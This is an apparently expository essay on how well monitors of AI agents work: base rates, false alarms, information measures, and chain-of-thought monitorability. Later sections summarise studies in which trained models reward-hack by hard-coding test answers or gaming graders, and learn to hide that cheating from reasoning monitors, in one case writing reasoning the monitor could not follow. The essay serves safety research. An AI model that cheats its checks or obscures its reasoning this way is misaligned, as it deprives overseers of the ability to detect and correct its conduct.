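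The same rule works for silence. The ratio is now the share of events missed divided by the share of other sessions correctly left unflagged, which is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.101. Silence therefore cuts the odds roughly tenfold, from 1 to 9,999 to 1 to 98,990, so the event has a probability of about 1 in 99,000. Most of that reassurance comes from the event's rarity, because if we had no monitor and assumed every session was fine, we would be wrong only once in 10,000 sessions.

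Suppose the same monitor, with the same two rates, were applied to sessions of which 10% contain the event. About 91% of its flags would then be right, and an unflagged session would have a 1.1% chance of containing the event. The higher base rate alone would make flags far more trustworthy and silences far less so.

### The base-rate problem

Computer security researchers ran into this problem with *intrusion detection systems*, which watch a network or computer for signs of an attack. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. People tend to guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake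 known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Counting every ten records as one case gives 100,000 cases a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is 0.002%. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms. Axelsson calculates what share of them would be right:

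| Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 2% |

Lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% makes little difference, but a hundredfold rise in the false alarm rate makes the alarms nearly worthless. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits how well an intrusion detection system can perform and would have to be about 1 in 100,000. In 1999 he doubted that systems could reach that rate while still catching at least half of all intrusions.

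The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this target with published tests. Several systems had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including all those that used descriptive statistics to look for unusual behaviour. A few others came close to the target. Axelsson was unsure whether they would do as well in real use, partly because he suspected that one set of tests had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic.

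The arithmetic is sound, but "limiting factor" also depends on an assumption about how people respond to alarms. Axelsson assumes that an officer will stop taking alarms seriously if half or more are false. He bases this on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. An organisation that could review all 10,089 flags in the running example would find 90 events, and its remaining problem would be the 10 events the monitor missed.

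Recent tests of AI monitors show how much the choice of base rate matters. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors for agents that go rogue. Its best monitor, a language model acting as a judge, has a hit rate of 95.4% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%, so its likelihood ratio is about 17. In the test set, 8.1% of runs are rogue, and 60% of the judge's flags are right. A monitor based on fixed patterns catches 86% of rogue runs but also flags 78% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.1, and 8.9% of its flags are right, compared with 8.1% if it flagged runs at random. The 8.1% base rate is only the share of rogue runs in the test set, although *StepShield* describes it as realistic. At the running example's base rate of 0.01%, only about one in 590 of the judge's flags would be right.

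Test sets contain many more events than ordinary use does because researchers need enough events to study. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore reject the F1 score, a popular measure that combines precision and hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Since precision depends on the base rate, so does F1, and a high F1 on a balanced test can be misleading. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict an unethical act from an agent's earlier steps, using equal numbers of ethical and unethical sequences. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, has an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same score a monitor would get by flagging everything. This is three times the average F1 of Qwen3Guard-8B, a larger model built for safety monitoring. With a base rate of 0.01%, a monitor that flags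 everything would have an F1 of 0.0002.

Pramod and colleagues instead report hit rates with the false alarm rate held below 10%. This avoids the dependence on base rate and allows a fair comparison between monitors, but a monitor may still be unusable at that setting. In the running example, a 10% false alarm rate would produce about 100,000 false flags, and at most 0.1% of all flags would be right.

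### Two ways of being nearly sound

A monitor is sound exactly when its false alarm rate is zero, since both mean that it raises no false flags. Its precision is then 100%, provided it raises any flags. For a perfect monitor, "it never flags a harmless session" and "its flags are always right" are the same claim.

The two claims are equivalent only when there are no false flags. A seller could call the monitor in the running example "99% sound" and defend that by citing its 1% false alarm rate, but a buyer who took it to mean that 99% of flags are right would be badly misled, because nearly all of them are wrong.

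The formula for precision shows what separates them. With p for the base rate:

precision = p / (p + (1 − p) × false alarm rate / hit rate)

*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) shows that a monitor affects precision, the share of its flags that are right, only through the ratio of its detection rate to its false alarm rate. Precision otherwise depends on how common real problems are where people use the monitor. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check citations, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are right if 2% of references are bad, so a flag only about doubles the odds that a reference is bad.

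High precision isn't enough either. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that precision reaches its maximum when the false alarm rate goes to zero, even if the hit rate goes to zero with it. In the running example, a monitor that flagged only the most blatant event would have 100% precision but miss the other 99.

Anyone quoting either rate also has to say what counts as one case. Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% for each action an agent takes. If a session has 20 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a similar example for probes, in which a 5% rate per opportunity becomes 40% over ten independent opportunities. If the errors are not independent, the rate over all ten could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the rate per opportunity is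 not enough to calculate it.

Base rates have the same problem. *HALLMARK* cites a count by the company GPTZero, which found 53 affected papers among 4,841 at a conference, or about 1.1%. The base rate for individual references must be much lower, since a paper contains many references and counts as affected even if only some of them are bad, so the 4.0% figure is probably optimistic.

### Choosing a threshold

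Suppose our monitor is a probe, and its developers raise the threshold τ until the probe flags 50% of sessions with the event and 0.01% of sessions without it.

| | Lower τ | Higher τ |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 50 |
| Misses | 10 | 50 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 100 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 33% |

A flag at the higher threshold is much stronger evidence of the event, but that threshold misses five times as many events. Of the 10,089 sessions in the table that exceed the lower threshold, about 150 also exceed the higher one, and a third of those contain the event. Of the other 9,939, only 40 (0.4%) contain it. A reviewer who sees only a flag at the lower threshold can't tell which group a session belongs to, and so has to treat both alike.

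The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It begins at (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. A monitor that flags sessions at random lies on the diagonal between these points, and a useful monitor lies above it. Axelsson notes that the curve should not dip below a straight line between any two of its points, because a developer could reach every point on that line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends.

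The slope of a line from (0, 0) to a point on the curve is the likelihood ratio at that point. Rare events require a high ratio, so the useful thresholds are close to the left edge of the graph. Our two thresholds have false alarm rates of 1% and 0.01%, which look almost the same on a graph running from 0 to 100%, although the first produces a hundred times as many false flags.

Developers cannot always set a monitor to the false alarm rate they want. Some of the language models that Pramod and colleagues test give scores from 1 to 10. One design gave the highest score to about a quarter of the harmless transcripts in one of their tests. Any threshold that flags anything then flags at least that quarter, so its developers cannot reduce the false alarm rate to 10%, let alone 0.009%.

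Developers can set a threshold using only sessions they know to be harmless. This fixes the false alarm rate without their having to know how common the event is, but it takes a lot of sessions if the rate has to be low. Suppose they place τ at the highest score among m harmless sessions. If the true false alarm rate were α, the chance that none of the m sessions would have scored above τ is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most α, they therefore need

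m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Gao calculates that this requires 59 independent harmless cases for a rate of 5%. By the same formula, it requires about 33,000 for a rate of 0.009%, at which half the flags in the running example would be right. The cases must also resemble those the monitor will be used on. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

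### Measuring information in bits

The likelihood ratio describes one flag or one silence. To describe the monitor as a whole, we can ask how much it reduces our uncertainty on average. Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(E) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event with a 0.01% probability has an entropy of only 0.00147 bits, because we can nearly always predict correctly that it won't happen. Over a million sessions this adds up to about 1,473 bits, so recording which sessions contained the event takes at least about 1,473 binary digits on average.

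The *mutual information* between the event and the flag is the average reduction in entropy from learning whether the monitor raised a flag:

I(E; F) = H(E) − H(E | F)

Here H(E | F) is the average uncertainty that remains. In the running example, we calculate it in three steps:

1. After a flag, the event has a probability of 0.892%, and the entropy is 0.0735 bits. There are 10,089 flags, so about 742 bits remain in the flagged sessions.
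2. After silence, the probability is 0.00101%, and the entropy is 0.000182 bits. There are 989,911 silences, so about 180 bits remain there.
3. The total remaining is 922 bits. The monitor has therefore removed 1,473 − 922 = 551 bits.

Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, divide the mutual information by the original entropy to get a measure they call *intrusion detection capability*:

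C_ID = I(E; F) / H(E)

C_ID is 0 for a monitor whose flags are unrelated to the event and 1 for a perfect monitor. For our monitor it is 551 / 1,473, or about 0.37. Mutual information alone would also give the highest score to a monitor that flagged every session without the event and none with it, since we could reverse its verdicts. Gu and colleagues therefore set C_ID to 0 whenever the hit rate is below the false alarm rate.

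This monitor removes over a third of the uncertainty about which sessions contain an event, even though fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Without the flags, the 100 events could be anywhere among a million sessions. The flags place 90 of them within about 10,000 sessions, and the chance of finding an event in any other session is then very small. For a flagged session, however, the uncertainty increases. Before the flag we could be almost sure that nothing had happened in that session, and afterwards the entropy is 50 times as high.

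Skyrms's log ratios give the same total. Each of the 90 true flags adds 6.48 bits, about 583 in total, and each of the 10 misses subtracts 3.31 bits. The 9,999 false flags subtract only about 128 bits in total, because each one only slightly lowers the probability of the correct answer, "no event". The 989,901 correct silences add about 128 bits back. A false flag therefore reduces the total very little, although someone still has to spend time reviewing it.

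C_ID supports Axelsson's view that when events are rare, reducing false alarms matters most. Gu and colleagues consider a monitor that misses 10% of events and flags 10% of other cases. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, its C_ID is 0.14. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises C_ID to 0.18, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% instead raises it to 0.31.

Unlike precision, C_ID also penalises misses heavily. The same paper compares two detectors at this base rate. The first catches 99% of intrusions with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, and the second catches 70% with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The second has slightly higher precision (0.7% against 0.5%), but the first has a much higher C_ID (0.49 against 0.34).

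### Information the monitor never receives

A monitor bases its verdict on certain features of a session, such as the agent's commands or a model's activations. If two sessions have identical features, a monitor that follows a fixed rule has to treat them identically, even if the event happened in only one. The *data processing inequality* is the general form of this limit. If the event affects the flag only through the features Z, then

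I(E; F) ≤ I(E; Z)

In a second 2006 paper, *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems*, Gu and colleagues apply this to detectors. The proof takes four steps:

1. We can split the information that the features and the flag together contain about the event in two ways: I(E; F) + I(E; Z | F), or I(E; Z) + I(E; F | Z).
2. The monitor computes its flag from the features alone, so once we know the features, the flag adds nothing: I(E; F | Z) = 0.
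3. Hence I(E; F) = I(E; Z) − I(E; Z | F).
4. Mutual information is never negative, so I(E; F) cannot exceed I(E; Z).

Dividing step 3 by H(E) gives C_ID = C_R − L_C. C_R is the share of the original uncertainty that the features could remove, and L_C is the share that the monitor loses when it turns the features into a verdict.

Suppose the event is an agent leaking confidential data, and the monitor can see only whether the agent sent a file. The agent sent a file in 90 of the 100 sessions with a leak and in 9,999 of the sessions without one. If the monitor flags every session with a sent file, we get the running example. C_R and C_ID are both 0.374, so classification loses no information, and no other rule could do better with this feature.

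Suppose the monitor can also see the recipient, which is enough to identify all but 100 of the harmless transfers as harmless. C_R rises to 0.749. A monitor that ignores the recipient and still flags every transfer keeps its C_ID of 0.374, but its L_C is now 0.375, which a better classifier could recover. A developer can therefore use the two quantities to decide whether to improve the classifier or give it more information to work with.

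To make C_R easier to measure, Gu and colleagues sort feature patterns into three groups: those that come only from normal traffic, only from attacks, or from both. The bound can fail if we calculate C_R from these groups, because a classifier may still distinguish patterns within the third. For example, when our monitor's only feature is whether the agent sent a file, "file sent" and "no file sent" both belong to the third group. The grouped features then contain no information about the leak, yet C_ID is 0.374. The bound is guaranteed to hold only if we calculate C_R from the full features.

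A threshold also discards information. The probe with two thresholds described earlier has a C_ID of 0.374 when it flags at the lower threshold and 0.373 when it flags at the higher one. If the monitor instead reports whether the score is below both thresholds, between them or above both, C_ID rises to 0.53. Developers could often make a monitor more informative by passing on its score.

Gao uses the same reasoning to set an "information ceiling" for probes. A model computes its activations from its input, so if the computation is deterministic, someone with the full input and unlimited ability to analyse it could learn nothing more from the activations. A probe can still outperform a small text classifier, because the model has already done much of the interpretation, and the inequality limits only how much information is present, not how easy it is to use. Similarly, a monitor that reads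 only a chain of thought can't get more information than the text contains. An investigator who checks a flag against other evidence, such as the recipient's mailbox, isn't subject to the monitor's limit, because that evidence did not pass through the monitor.

### Can one number rank monitors?

Gu and colleagues propose C_ID as an objective way to compare detectors and choose thresholds. They argue that the alternative, adding up the harm from misses and false alarms, relies on subjective estimates of that harm. They calculate C_ID for every point on a detector's ROC curve and pick the threshold where it is highest. In an experiment in their second paper, they used this method to choose a threshold for PAYL, a detector that looks for unusual byte patterns in web traffic. PAYL then caught 98% of attack packets with a false alarm rate of 0.16%, for a C_ID of 0.74. The base rate was 0.08%,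 so about a third of its alarms were right.

The two thresholds in the running example have almost equal C_IDs, 0.374 and 0.373, but few people would be indifferent between them. The lower threshold catches 40 more events and raises 9,899 more false flags, or about 250 for each extra event. It is the better choice only if missing an event is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. C_ID alone can't determine which is better, because it doesn't account for the harm from a leak or the value of a reviewer's time.

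C_ID implicitly assigns costs to misses and false alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues show that maximising it is the same as minimising an expected cost, where the cost of each outcome is −log P(truth | verdict). At the best point on the curve they study, this makes a miss about 59 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same formula, for small changes to our monitor, one miss counts as much as about 760 false alarms at the lower threshold and 22 at the higher one. Nobody chose these ratios, and they change whenever the monitor or the base rate does. Gu and colleagues suggest adding weights to C_ID when a good estimate of the costs is available, but this requires the subjective judgments they wanted to avoid.

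If the costs are known, Cárdenas and colleagues give a rule for choosing the threshold on a smooth ROC curve. The best point is where the curve's slope equals

(1 − p) / p × (extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required slope is about 10 in the running example. The developers should keep lowering τ as long as every 1,000 extra false flags catch at least one extra event. As the event becomes rarer, the required slope increases, until it may be best not to use the monitor at all.

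Another measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), doesn't require a base rate or a judgment of how bad each kind of error is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. But it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose every session with the event scores higher than 92% of harmless sessions and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags only 5% of harmless sessions misses every session with the event.

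Gao found something similar when testing whether a probe could predict that an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.922 across individual attempts. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate per case, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases and so treats the result as inconclusive about this probe, but it is still a clear example of a useless alarm with a high AUROC. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with other data had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the monitor with the higher AUROC caught a smaller share of events (64% versus 72%), though the two monitors faced different tasks.

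Ranking monitors by precision gives the same order at every base rate, as *HALLMARK* observes, because the monitor with the higher likelihood ratio always has the higher precision. Our higher threshold therefore ranks above the lower one at every base rate, but only because precision doesn't count its 40 extra misses.

If one monitor has a higher hit rate than another at every false alarm rate strictly between 0% and 100%, its curve lies above the other's throughout that range. It is then at least as good whatever the base rate and however bad misses are compared with false alarms, as long as both are undesirable. When the curves cross, which monitor is better depends on how common the event is and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

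## What must a model's reasoning contain for a monitor to work?

A monitor that reads a chain of thought depends on what the model writes there. Ordinary training rewards the model for its answer, not for mentioning what the monitor checks for.

### Why read the reasoning as well as the output?

Baker and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on coding tasks where a model could earn its reward by cheating. Monitors that read the model's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions and outputs, even though the evidence of cheating on tests is in the program itself. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the monitors that read the reasoning caught cheating "with high reliability".

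*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied a different task, in which models received misleading hints. A monitor reading only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which a model acknowledged in its reasoning that the hint had influenced it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which tested models that run the same layers repeatedly, also found that monitors did much worse when they saw only the final answers. In several examples, the model linked its answer to a cue while reasoning but left the link out of the final answer.

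This is probably because reasoning is easier to interpret than output. A monitor may not notice that a long program works for only two inputs, but it will probably understand a sentence in which the model proposes to hard-code the answers. The output is still worth reading because a model can describe an honest plan and then do something else.

### The ideal monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what the reasoning has to contain. They use four variables:

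- X is the prompt.
- Z is the chain of thought, which the model writes after reading X.
- O is the output, which the model produces from X and Z.
- Y is the monitored attribute, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The paper assumes that the event Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the reasoning can affect Y only by changing the output. This assumption suits cheating in code, but not events that depend on *why* a model did something, since a model that fails a test on purpose can give the same wrong answer as one that doesn't know the right answer. The paper leaves open whether its analysis covers such cases.

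Their ideal monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. It knows how likely the model is to produce each output o after that reasoning, and how likely each output is to have the attribute. It combines the two:

P(Y | X, Z) = Σₒ P(o | X, Z) × P(Y | X, o)

The monitor then gives the more probable verdict. If 70% of the programs that could come after a chain of thought would cheat, the monitor flags that chain of thought and is right 70% of the time.

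The *uplift*, δ, is the accuracy of this monitor minus that of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. This differs from the advantage that Baker and colleagues found, which was over monitors that saw the output. Under the assumption about Y, an ideal monitor that saw the output would do at least as well as one that read the reasoning, so real monitors can do better with the reasoning only because they are not ideal.

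### How much accuracy can the reasoning add?

Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the attribute and the reasoning for someone who already knows the prompt. The formula requires it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The proof has four steps:

1. An ideal monitor can ignore the reasoning, so having it cannot lower accuracy. Hence δ ≥ 0.
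2. Reading a chain of thought changes the probabilities of the possible verdicts. The probability of the best verdict cannot rise by more than the sum of all these changes.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2D), where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.
4. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average of D over all prompts and chains of thought is I(Y; Z | X).

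The bound could be halved by tightening step 2. Probabilities add up to 1, so a rise in one requires an equal total fall in the others, and the best verdict can gain at most half the sum.

The result is most useful when the reasoning contains little information about the attribute. If it contains 0.005 nats, the uplift is at most 10 percentage points, or 5 with the tighter bound. When the reasoning contains a lot of information, the bound is almost uninformative. For example, if half the outputs have the attribute and the reasoning always reveals which ones, the uplift is 50 percentage points but the bound is 118.

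The paper also gives the minimum information needed for a given accuracy. For an attribute that is present about half the time, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% requires at least 0.53 and 99% at least 0.92.

### When the reasoning predicts the output but not the event

It is tempting to think that monitoring will work as long as the model really uses its reasoning to produce its output. Anwar and colleagues show that this is necessary but not sufficient, by splitting the information that the reasoning contains about the output into two parts:

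I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the attribute, and the second concerns everything else about the output. The proof is the same as for the data processing inequality, but with different variables. It works because the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output, so once we know those, the reasoning adds no information about the attribute: I(Y; Z | O, X) = 0.

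If the uplift is positive, the bound implies that I(Y; Z | X) is positive too. Neither part of I(O; Z | X) can be negative, so I(O; Z | X) must also be positive. But a positive I(O; Z | X) doesn't guarantee positive uplift, because all the shared information could be in the second part.

Suppose we ask a model for a program that sorts customer records. In its reasoning, it chooses between two sorting methods, each half the time, and it always uses the method it chose. With either method, one program in ten also sends the records to an outside address, and the model never mentions this in its reasoning.

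| Method chosen in the reasoning | Program only sorts | Program also sends the records out |
|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | 45% | 5% |
| Merge sort | 45% | 5% |

The output has 1.47 bits of uncertainty, and the reasoning removes 1 bit by revealing the method. But the probability of a leak is 10% whichever method the model uses, so I(Y; Z | X) is zero. The ideal monitor always predicts "no leak" and is right 90% of the time, with or without the reasoning. If the reasoning always mentioned the address when the model was going to use it, it would supply the other 0.47 bits and the monitor would always be right.

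Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model cannot do the task without it. If the model needs the reasoning, I(O; Z | X) must be positive, which is necessary for a monitor to work but not sufficient.

Bürger and colleagues found a case in which a model needed its reasoning to reach the right answer, but the reasoning didn't show everything that influenced that answer. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to diagnose thyroid disease from patients' records, and studied records for which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. They then removed one fact from the record and measured how much less often the model was right. For example, if it is right in 50% of attempts with the fact and 40% without it, the fact made the difference in at least a fifth of the correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex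 influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never gave either as a factor in its reasoning.

The researchers also added each fact only after the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so the facts mostly influenced the model while it was reasoning. The theory of Anwar and colleagues may not cover this case, because the monitored attribute is a reason for the answer. The result still counts against assuming that necessary reasoning is monitorable.

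### Two errors that real monitors make

A real monitor has to estimate both things that the ideal monitor knows. Anwar and colleagues name an error for each:

- The *information gap* is the error in predicting the output from the reasoning. For example, a model writes that it will "use the usual shortcut", meaning that it will hard-code the answers, and the monitor takes this to mean a well-known algorithm.
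- The *elicitation error* is the error in judging the output. A monitor may know exactly what program the model will write and still not recognise that it leaks data.

Both are average Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true probabilities and the monitor's estimates. If ε is the divergence between the ideal monitor's final probabilities and the real monitor's, then

ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error

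and the real monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal. To prove the first inequality, the authors consider the output and the attribute together. The divergence for the pair is exactly the sum of the two errors, and ignoring the output afterwards cannot increase it.

Developers can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor that predicts the monitored model well, or by training the monitor on examples of that model's prompts, reasoning and outputs. The gap is zero when a model monitors itself, which would explain why Stickland and Korbak (2025) found that a model trained to reason in code was its own best monitor. However, a model monitoring itself might refuse to report its own misconduct, which would count as elicitation error. Developers can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, giving it more time to think, or finding better ways to ask for its judgment.

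Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are poor at hiding meaning in ordinary text. Many known monitor failures fit this expectation, such as accepting a misleading excuse or obeying instructions planted in the text. The expectation is hard to check in general, because a language model that reads some reasoning and replies "cheating" doesn't give separate estimates for the two steps.

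### Reasoning can become uninformative without pressure on it

Anwar and colleagues tested their theory with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that earn the most reward more likely. They left a loophole in each of three tasks:

- **Python:** the model sees two of a problem's three tests and earns its reward by passing those two. It can cheat by hard-coding the answers to them. The researchers first trained it on examples of such code so that it would try this.
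- **Mathematics:** the grader accepts the correct answer or any negative number, and the model's instructions hint that negative answers earn more.
- **Lean:** the model translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earns its reward if the translation compiles. It can cheat with a trivial statement that compiles but means something else.

The models and the monitor were all versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The monitor read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. Some models were trained on the task reward alone. Others also earned a reward when the monitor found no cheating, and a third group earned a further reward for mutual information between reasoning and output. These were the results at the end of training:

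| Task | Reward | Attempts that cheated | Monitor's accuracy | Genuine successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 3.3% |
| Python | Task + monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 25.4% |
| Python | Task + monitor + information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor + information | 1.3% | 94.3% | 19.0% |
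| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Lean | Task + monitor + information | 25.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |

When training used only the task reward, it neither rewarded nor penalised the content of the reasoning, but the monitor still misjudged most attempts in mathematics and Lean. The model cheated in nearly every mathematics attempt, so we can infer that the monitor's hit rate there was at most about 32%. In one geometry problem whose correct answer was 1, the model reasoned about areas in the usual way and then answered −1, and the monitor judged the attempt genuine. The grader checks only the answer, so normal-looking mathematics followed by a minus sign earns the full reward. In Python, by contrast, the model often wrote that it would hard-code the answers, and the monitor usually caught it.

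Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor reduced the hit rate to at most 7% in mathematics and 1% in Lean. In Python, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to describe a general solution while still hard-coding the answers.

The hints make the mathematics task somewhat artificial, but Yan and Hewitt found a similar effect without hints in three larger models (*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). They trained one copy of each model on a correct reward and another on a faulty one, with the same prompts. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. Across three tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating on average. A more capable monitor did somewhat better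 on two tasks, but not on the third, where models learned to favour answers written by Google's Gemini and rarely mentioned this in their reasoning.

The mathematics result also shows that "uninformative reasoning" only partly explains the monitor's failure. An ideal monitor would have the information that this model cheats 99% of the time, and would flag every attempt without reading the reasoning. The real monitor apparently relied on the assumption that the answer would follow from the reasoning. This is an information gap by the authors' definition, although they expect elicitation error to dominate.

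Conversely, mutual information can be low when the reasoning openly describes what the model is doing. In the Python runs with only the task reward, estimated mutual information was 0.002 nats, although the monitor was right 92.5% of the time. If a model cheats in almost every attempt and its reasoning describes the cheating each time, one chain of thought does little to distinguish its output from the others.

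### Rewarding informative reasoning

The mutual-information reward doesn't require anyone to label attempts as honest or cheating. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt x. For an attempt with reasoning z and output o, the researchers calculate

log P(o | z, x) − log [average of P(o | zₖ, x) over all 16 chains of thought zₖ]

The score is high when the output is more likely after its own reasoning than after the others. Suppose the model would produce an output with probability 0.8 after its own reasoning, but only 0.05 after each of the other 15 chains of thought. The average over all 16 is about 0.097, so the score is log(0.8 / 0.097), or about 2.1 nats. If all 16 made the output equally likely, the score would be zero. The researchers then divide the score by the length of the output, rescale it and cap it.

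With this reward added, cheating fell from 72% to 12% in Python and from 97% to 1% in mathematics, but only from 98% to 26% in Lean. The Python model genuinely solved 71% of problems, compared with 78% for a model trained with all three tests.

The reward targets I(O; Z | X), not I(Y; Z | X), so in principle it could produce reasoning like that in the sorting example, with more detail about the method and nothing about the leak. The paper proves that if training adds information to the reasoning without removing any, an ideal monitor's probabilities will be no worse for any attribute and better for at least one. The improved attribute is not guaranteed to be the one the developers care about.

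A model could also earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning. In Lean, 53% of chains of thought contained the whole output. Removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the three tasks, so copying doesn't explain the results.

A private code is a more serious possibility, because the reward uses the model's own probabilities and the model can understand its code even if the monitor can't. The researchers tested this by rewarding a smaller model for solving equations while convincing the monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its reasoning and still solved almost 60% of the equations. They then trained it five times with the information reward. In one run, the model gave up fooling the monitor, and in three it partly succeeded at both solving the equations and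 fooling the monitor. In the fifth, it wrote reasoning that the monitor could not follow. That run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model also failed at the equations.

### Why accuracy misleads when the event is rare

In the running example, a useless monitor that never flags is more accurate than one that catches 90 of the 100 events. The monitor that never flags is right in 999,900 of 1,000,000 sessions (99.99%), while the other is right in only 989,991 (99.0%) because of its false flags.

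The same problem affects the uplift. Suppose the prompts contain no information about the event, and the reasoning contains exactly the information in our monitor's flags. After a flag, the probability of the event is still 0.9%, so an ideal monitor that must give the more probable verdict returns "no event" every time. The uplift is zero, although the reasoning narrows the search for 90 events from a million sessions to about 10,000.

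The accuracies in the experiments are therefore good evidence that monitoring failed when nearly every attempt cheated, since accuracy was then close to the hit rate, but poor evidence that it later recovered. After training with the information reward, only 1.3% of mathematics attempts cheated, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the real one. In Lean, it would have been right 74% of the time, compared with 51%. The fall in cheating is a real improvement, but the accuracy figures don't show that the monitor could find the cheating that remained.

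*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), reports the hit and false alarm rates separately. They took a Python model that had learned to hide its cheating and trained it further with an information reward aimed at its least informative reasoning. In one version, they also limited how much the model's output after a given chain of thought could change, which makes it harder for the model to give old words new meanings. As a control, they rewarded another copy only for longer reasoning.

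| Model | Attempts that cheated | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.3 |
| Information reward, no limit | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 2.7 |
| Information reward with limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 |

Before the further training, the monitor flagged honest attempts more often than dishonest ones, so a flag was evidence *against* cheating. The version without the limit had the highest hit rate, but its many false alarms made each flag weaker evidence of cheating than in the version with the limit, where the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. With that version's hit and false-alarm rates, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct if cheating were as rare as the event in the running example.

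## When can a monitor be guaranteed sound, complete or both?

Hit rates and false alarm rates describe tested sessions. To guarantee that a monitor is sound or complete, we need a proof that covers every session it could encounter, including those an attacker designs. Such proofs exist, but they depend on which event the monitor is meant to detect, what it can observe and how soon it has to answer.

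### Rules about a growing record

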